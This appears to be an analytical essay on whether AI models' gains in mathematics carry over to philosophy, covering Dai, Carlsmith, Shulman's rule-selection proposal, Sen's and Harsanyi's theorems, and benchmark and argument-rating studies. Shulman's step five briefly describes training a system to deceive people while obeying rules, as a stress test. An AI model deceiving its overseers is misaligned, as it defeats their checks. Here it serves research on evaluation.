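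Dai compares philosophy to a Turing machine that may keep changing its answer. Such a machine counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is right. It can do things that ordinary Turing machines can't, such as find out whether a program ever stops. It writes "never stops", runs the program, and changes the answer to "stops" if the program does. The final answer is always right, but someone who sees "never stops" can't tell whether that answer is final. Dai thinks we are in the same position with philosophical conclusions.

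Dai also divided philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, evaluate them, and change in ways that affect what they propose and how they evaluate it. He thought a model could perhaps learn to evaluate, but doubted it could learn the other two, because there are too few examples of people having new philosophical ideas and because nobody can observe the changes in a thinker's mind. Language models can now produce any number of philosophical arguments, so proposing ideas looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2019, although most of those arguments are familiar. Dai's point about hidden changes still seems right. Brouwer's writings show that he stopped thinking the law of excluded middle was empty between 1907 and 1908, but they don't show what made him see his mistake.

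Dai argues, against Williamson, that we have explicit accounts of what mathematicians and scientists do, but not of what philosophers do. Set theory gives axioms from which most of mathematics follows. For science there is Solomonoff induction, an idealized rule for learning from data that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

This is a real difference, but it may matter less than Dai thinks. Mathematicians proved theorems for two thousand years before anyone wrote down the axioms of set theory. Nobody has a complete set of rules for English either, yet models learned to write it from examples. Dai could answer that any fluent speaker can recognize a mistake in English, but people often can't recognize one in philosophy.

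Someone once suggested to Dai that his being good at both cryptography and philosophy was no coincidence. He replied that many people were far better than him at technical work but far worse at philosophy, and that most cryptographers are intelligent and careful but not especially good philosophers. A moderate correlation between the two talents would produce this pattern, so his experience is evidence that they are not a single skill, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated.

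Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, agrees with Dai only in part. He expects that AI systems will eventually, by default, be able to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and he worries more about whether they actually will. He expects the ability because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including philosophy. Even if that is true, it is almost no help in deciding whether mathematical ability carries over to philosophy, because it doesn't cover a system that is superhuman at mathematics and not yet at anything else. Carlsmith also accepts that people may want good philosophy from AI before the ability develops by default.

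His main example of a hard case is manipulation. Suppose an AI system can predict that a person will answer yes to one wording of a question and no to another. It can't avoid influencing the answer, and it can't ask the person which wording is fair, because the wording of that question could influence the answer too. People have had little practice with such cases. The system would have to extend the ordinary concept of manipulation to them, much as philosophers test a definition of knowledge against unusual examples.

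Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do philosophy, at least in ethics. If so, good philosophy partly means reasoning as people do, and teaching it would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. Reading human text should then help more than solving equations. Carlsmith also thinks philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that lack an answer key. People can eventually grade a forecast about 2030, but agreement among philosophers on an ethical question doesn't show that they are right.

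Developers could train models on judges' grades where they have no answer key. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, suggests having human philosophers grade a model's reasoning, whether or not they accept its conclusions. Training on those grades would improve the model, which would then grade the next one, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write, which is plausible, since many people can tell that a book is brilliant without being able to write it. But if the first judges are too easily impressed by confident prose, each new model learns to write it and then rewards it in its successor. In a conversation with Adelstein for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that this repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to.

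### Shulman's proposal

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to get from checkable questions to philosophical ones. He described it in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice:

1. Write down rules of good reasoning in ordinary language. One rule might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data, and another to ask whether you would judge an argument the same way if it helped the other political side.
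2. Train AI systems to follow different sets of these rules.
3. See which set gives the best results on questions whose answers people know or can find out.
4. Prefer a small and simple set, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in the rules.
5. Train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
6. Apply the surviving rules to questions that nobody can check.

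Shulman's best evidence that rules matter comes from Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before the researchers know the result. He says about half the studies in prestigious journals hold up when others repeat them, while Registered Reports hold up about as often as they should. He would also test rules on harder questions, such as whether a system with only the data available in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics.

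The last step assumes that success on checkable questions transfers to philosophy, which is in doubt. Suppose we test a hundred sets of rules, and their success on checkable questions and in philosophy is normally distributed with a correlation of *r*. The best of the hundred on checkable questions will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on those questions. Its expected advantage in philosophy is *r* × 2.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations if *r* = 0.6 and 0.25 if *r* = 0.1. We can't estimate *r* without scores for philosophy, and if we had those scores we wouldn't need the proposal.

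Some rules may also have no effect on any answer that can be checked. Two systems could reason identically about everything except ethics, where one trusts judgements about particular cases and the other trusts general principles. They would score the same in physics and forecasting but might disagree about whether it is ever right to kill one person to save five. A rule can also succeed in science for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Physicists learned to distrust their intuitions about motion because experiments contradicted them, but a philosopher who distrusted moral intuitions as much might have no starting point for reasoning about ethics.

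Shulman could reply that transfer between checkable subjects can be tested. Researchers could choose rules by their results in chemistry and then test them on history, or choose them on questions with plenty of data and test them on questions with very little. If the same rules kept working best in subjects that seem to have nothing in common, we could reasonably expect them to help in philosophy too. In 2023, Dai objected to an earlier version of Shulman's idea. He thought it suspicious that the same methods should work equally well for science and philosophy when people seem to make progress in them so differently. Tests across many subjects would weaken this objection but not remove it, because philosophy might differ from all of them in the same way.

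### Gödel and Penrose as a test

Gödel and Penrose had outstanding records on questions whose answers can be checked, then reasoned about questions that nobody can check. Few specialists accept Penrose's argument that the mind is not a computer, or Gödel's argument that time does not pass. So a person can be extremely reliable about theorems without producing persuasive philosophy.

Even if the specialists are mistaken, Gödel's platonism and Brouwer's intuitionism can't both be right, so at least one great mathematician was wrong about the nature of his own subject. Trusting whoever has proved the best theorems would have led to contradictory conclusions.

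This refutes the strongest version of the assumption, that success on checkable questions guarantees success on the rest. But two famous people are too small and unusual a sample to estimate how large the correlation is.

They are also an imperfect model of Shulman's proposal. He would select rules of reasoning, but neither man wrote his down or tested them against other people's. Both had proved themselves mainly in mathematics and physics, while Shulman wants rules that also work in forecasting and social science, where overconfidence does more harm and proofs are rarely available. A rule that requires stating the opponents' best case before answering it might have helped Penrose, who argued against a version of their view that few of them held. People can discover by experiment that this rule improves forecasts. If Penrose failed because he ignored a rule that would have passed such tests,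 his failure may even support the proposal.

### Proofs in moral philosophy

Mathematical ability should help most with the parts of philosophy where people prove theorems, and ethics has more of these than one might expect. In 1970 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved that two attractive principles conflict. His example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

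| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose that each man's own wishes settle whether it is better for him to read the book or for nobody to, and that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it. Then:

1. It is better that nobody reads the book than that the prude does, because the prude prefers this.
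2. It is better that the lewd man reads it than that nobody does, because the lewd man prefers this.
3. It is better that the prude reads it than that the lewd man does, because they both prefer this.

Each of the three outcomes is now worse than one of the others, so none is best. Proof software can check an argument like this, so training on checkable answers could reward a model for finding one.

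The proof shows that we have to give up at least one of the axioms, but it doesn't show which. Sen thought that the principle about what everyone prefers should sometimes give way, because what each man reads is none of the other's business. The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that Sen had misdescribed rights. On his view, a right to choose one's own reading takes some decisions away from society rather than ranking outcomes, and society can rank only what remains. Nozick reached this objection without mathematics, by noticing that one of the axioms was a poor account of what people mean by a right.

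The same thing happened to a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society should both rank gambles by the standard rules of rational choice, and that society should be indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, which looks like a proof of something close to utilitarianism. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a case in which two people need something only one of them can have. If it is equally good for either to get it, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first person. Many people think the coin toss is better because it is fairer, and someone who agrees with them will reject one of the assumptions, even if the proof is valid.

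A model that is strong in mathematics could search many sets of axioms and find conflicts that people have missed, but most of its theorems would probably be worthless. For example, it could rename Sen's two readers as a company and its customer and add an axiom or two about honesty. The theorem would be new and valid but teach nobody anything. The proofs in this part of ethics are usually short, and an undergraduate in mathematics could write many of them. Sen and Harsanyi had to find axioms that people already believed but whose consequence nobody expected, and trainers can't use an answer key to reward a model for that.

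The philosopher Will MacAskill and his interviewer Robert Wiblin have discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. A model that is good at proofs could well be that useful to a philosopher who already has an interesting set of axioms. Someone still has to decide which axiom to give up, and a model can do that only if it has the same judgement about rights and fairness that Nozick and Diamond used.

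## What AI test results show about mathematics and philosophy

AI systems have become much better at mathematics, so if philosophy required the same skill, they should have become much better at philosophy too. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago an OpenAI model got 55% on a test of grade-school problems, which delighted the researchers. Children between nine and twelve got 60%. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

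Since then, models have produced new mathematics. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reports that OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when Koellner used it as an example in 2018. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

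People still had to determine what some of these proofs established. OpenAI announced in October that a model had put Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists first had to check that the Lean code corresponded to the right problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean proof of an earlier result, about the equations of fluid flow, differs from the paper published with it. Software can check that one line follows from another, but someone has to judge whether the formal statement means what people intended. Turing faced a harder version of this question in 1936, when he had to show that his machines matched the ordinary notion of calculation.

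No company could make a similar announcement about free will, because no software can check a theory of it. The lack of such news is therefore weak evidence about how good models are at philosophy. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. To find out, we need to test the same models on both mathematics and philosophy.

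### One factor behind most of the scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank the same models. The median rank correlation, which is based on models' places in the ranking instead of their scores, was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. (Epoch AI's account of its method gives the number of benchmarks as 15.) The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test does.

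Some of these correlations come from as few as five models. With five models, the rankings from two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. The correlation between any single pair of benchmarks can therefore be misleading, but the median is more reliable.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. The factor had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a test of graduate-level science and 0.87 with scores on a mathematics competition, where it explained 76% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the typical share for people at 40–60%, so abilities seem to be more closely correlated in AI models than in people.

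None of the ten benchmarks and none of Epoch AI's categories is devoted to philosophy. One of the ten, MMLU Pro, includes some multiple-choice philosophy questions, but a test with an answer key can't cover conceptual questions. If a good test of philosophy had a loading of 0.8, we would expect it to correlate with the mathematics competition at about 0.8 × 0.87 = 0.70, but nobody knows whether its loading would be close to 0.8.

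It could be much lower. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models picture puzzles that require inferring the missing part of a pattern. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. Poor vision probably explains much of this, and it wouldn't affect philosophy. Still, even when familiar tests share a strong general factor, a different kind of test may not share it.

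### Why release dates inflate the correlation

As the earlier example of two generations showed, even unrelated skills can correlate across models of different ages. One can correct for this by holding the release date fixed. Suppose that mathematics scores correlate at 0.9 with release date, philosophy scores at 0.8 with release date, and the two sets of scores at 0.75 with each other. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the date were the only link between the two skills, we would expect them to correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is nearly the whole 0.75. The standard formula for the correlation with date held fixed gives

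(0.75 − 0.72) / √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.03 / 0.26 ≈ 0.11

So the apparently strong link between the two skills nearly disappears among models of the same age. This result is very sensitive to the starting correlation of 0.75. If the starting correlation were 0.85, the same-age correlation would be 0.50, and if it were 0.70, the same-age correlation would be slightly negative.

Krakauer made a similar adjustment to real scores for 19 models on five benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark (correlations of about 0.69 to 0.85). After he removed the trend, the benchmarks still had an average correlation of 0.71. He gives the average before the adjustment as 0.82, but he reports the same figure for a larger set of eight benchmarks. The average for these five was probably closer to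 0.87, because a factor that explains 90% of the variance in five tests implies an average correlation of about (5 × 0.9 − 1) / 4. With either baseline, release date explains only part of the general factor, at least in subjects with answer keys.

Adjusting for date can also remove some of the correlation that comes from shared skill. If developers have steadily improved one reasoning skill that helps with both mathematics and philosophy, that skill is part of the reason newer models are better, and holding the date fixed would hide some of its effect. So while the raw correlation probably overstates shared skill, the adjusted one may understate it.

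Model size causes the same difficulty. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined a large public collection of scores. The dominant factor seemed to be a stand-in for model size, and a statistical model that separated size from ability fitted the data better.

### Signs of specialization

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second dimension beyond the general factor, of borderline statistical significance. Models high on this dimension did well at tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively badly at video questions and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

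Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability governs performance at everything, so improving it helps everywhere. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Both would produce much the same scores. Epoch AI takes the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

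If the general factor is deep, AI models should get better at philosophy whether or not anyone works on it. If it is contingent, they will get better only if a developer trains them for it, and philosophy has no answer key to train against and few paying customers. The correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories doesn't show which explanation is right, because developers have worked on every category in that comparison.

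Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening. It explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. For the four later models in his data, compared on a smaller set of four benchmarks, it explained 64%. He attributes the fall to developers specializing. But these samples are very small, and his significance tests did not confirm a second factor. The fall could also have happened because models were approaching full marks on the benchmarks, which narrows the spread of scores, makes random error a larger share of the remaining differences, and lowers correlations.

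He also interprets negative correlations between the five benchmarks as trade-offs between abilities, but his method would produce such correlations anyway. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the factor is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, the scores left after this subtraction have an average correlation of about −1/4. The negative correlations are therefore no reason to think that training a model in mathematics makes it worse at anything else.

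Within those leftovers, competition mathematics went together with graduate-level science, and grade-school arithmetic went together with programming. Since the two mathematics tests ended up in different groups, "better at mathematics" may be too coarse a description to predict much about philosophy.

### Models that judge philosophical arguments

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task much closer to philosophy. They collected texts that defend a position in ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics or AI safety, and critiques of those positions. People rated 951 critiques, about half of them written by language models, and the researchers measured how closely various models agreed with the human ratings.

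The raters judged arguments rather than conclusions. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism, for example, may agree that one objection to it is serious and another misses the point. For each critique, the raters scored how central the criticized claim was, how well the critique attacked it, whether the critique was correct, and how clear it was. They also gave an overall rating from 0 to 1.

One of the positions claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since Hume have thought impossible:

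1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three people rated this critique between 0 and 0.05, because saying what someone believes is a factual statement even if the belief is a moral one. Another critique is that the second premise is at fault because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. They rated this one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. It correctly identified the premise as a description of a belief, but then treated the "ought" inside the belief as if the premise had asserted it. Frege's 1892 analysis of belief sentences depended on much the same distinction between reporting a belief and asserting what is believed.

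The main score compares critiques of the same position. If a person rates one critique 0.9 and another 0.3, a model loses 0.6 for ranking them in the wrong order and 0.3 for rating them equally. The figures below are averages of these losses over 255 positions, so lower is better.

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 |
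| o1 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

GPT-5's loss was a little under half that of random ratings. The margins of error are about 0.02, so the top three are effectively tied. The ranking generally followed overall capability, with newer models ahead of older ones and large models ahead of small ones. For example, GPT-5 and its two smaller versions scored 0.080, 0.103 and 0.152. This is some evidence that judging philosophical arguments belongs to the same general factor as other skills. But larger models are usually better at mathematics too, so the ranking doesn't show a special connection between mathematics and philosophy.

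### Extended reasoning barely helped

Many recent AI models can work through a problem at length before answering, and this has greatly improved their mathematics. Cooper and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to how well models judged philosophical arguments. They compared ten pairs, some consisting of one model with the feature on and off, and others of two closely related models.

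| Model | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.135 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.138 | 0.139 |
| Magistral Medium / Mistral Medium | 0.141 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.149 | 0.142 |
| Magistral Small / Mistral Small | 0.150 | 0.165 |

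Six pairs improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. The average improvement was about 0.001.

Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If this guess is right, it is strong evidence against a single skill behind both mathematics and philosophy.

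Their comparison is an imperfect test of this guess because turning the feature off leaves the same trained network in place. If training on mathematics had improved a model's judgement in general, the improvement could appear in both columns. The models without the feature also reasoned in writing before giving their ratings, as Claude Opus 4 did about Aunt Dahlia, so the comparison was between longer and shorter reasoning.

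Longer reasoning can also fail for reasons unrelated to philosophy. Haznitrama and colleagues gave four models text-based pattern puzzles, each with eight possible answers, including a correct one. The models did better with extended reasoning turned off. The researchers thought the wrong options confused the models during long chains of thought.

The Mistral pair is more informative than most because Mistral made Magistral Medium by giving Mistral Medium reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The training greatly improved the model's mathematics, but its loss on the philosophical critiques fell only from 0.145 to 0.141, well within the margin of error. We would expect this if the two skills were separate. But Mistral Medium wasn't far ahead of random ratings, and a stronger model might have had more judgement for the training to improve.

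Results for other models in the study suggest the opposite. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within two days in April 2025. o3, which had much more training in extended reasoning, scored 0.094, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.127. Release date can't explain that gap, but the two models may also differ in size and in other training that OpenAI has not described. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than o1, which was far stronger at competition mathematics. The differences are so close to the margin of error that one can find a pair of models to support either view.

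### How far to trust the ratings

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the model scores measure agreement with her. Other members of the team rated some of the same critiques, which gives an idea of how personal her judgements were. On a second measure, roughly the average gap between two sets of ratings, three colleagues differed from her first ratings by 0.139 to 0.159, while GPT-5 differed from her ratings by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same critiques. Her colleagues therefore agreed with her somewhat more closely than GPT-5, the best model, did.

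For 52 of the critiques, the raters also discussed their disagreements at length and resolved all but three of the large ones. Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. This supports the idea that judging arguments is less subjective than judging conclusions. But the raters all belonged to one project, and a panel of philosophers with other interests might have agreed less.

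A model could also score well without following the arguments, by telling from the style of a critique whether a person or a model wrote it. Cooper and colleagues warn that the critiques models wrote tended to be weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote were almost always strong. More capable models are presumably better at recognizing these styles.

The newest model in the study is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the study tested none of the systems behind the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Cooper and colleagues already thought the best models were getting close to expert performance, and newer ones may have caught up with the raters. The study also covers only half of philosophical ability, because the models judged arguments but did not have to produce them.

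### A test that could separate the two abilities

Collecting more scores from existing models would probably not settle the question. A researcher would need about 85 models to reliably detect a correlation of 0.3 after controlling for date and size, and about 650 to detect the 0.11 in the release-date example. Many models are also variants of one another, so there are far fewer independent cases than models.

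An experiment on copies of one model would avoid this difficulty:

1. Take a model that has learned from text and make three copies.
2. Train the first on mathematics problems with checkable answers.
3. Train the second for just as long on another checkable subject, such as chemistry, and leave the third alone.
4. Give all three the same unpublished philosophical arguments, and have them both write objections and rate objections by other people.
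5. Rewrite their objections in a uniform style, and have several philosophers grade them without knowing which copy wrote which.

If the mathematics copy wrote better philosophy than the chemistry copy, mathematics would have a special link with philosophy. If both improved equally, the cause would more likely be some general habit, such as checking each step. If neither improved, the training would not have transferred, provided the test was sensitive enough to detect an improvement. To check its sensitivity, the researchers could include objections by good philosophers and by beginners and see whether the graders could tell them apart. They would also have to report how well the graders agreed with each other.

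A company that trains large models could afford this experiment. Cooper and colleagues took between five and fifteen minutes to rate a short critique. If each of the three copies wrote 200 objections and three philosophers graded every one, they would give 1,800 grades, which would take about 300 hours at ten minutes each. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several starting models, since any one model might be unusual.

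Researchers could also run the experiment in reverse, by training a copy of the model on philosophers' grades and then testing its mathematics. If both subjects rely on a single skill, training in either one should improve the other. If only mathematical training carried over, mathematical ability would look more like one of several skills that philosophers use.
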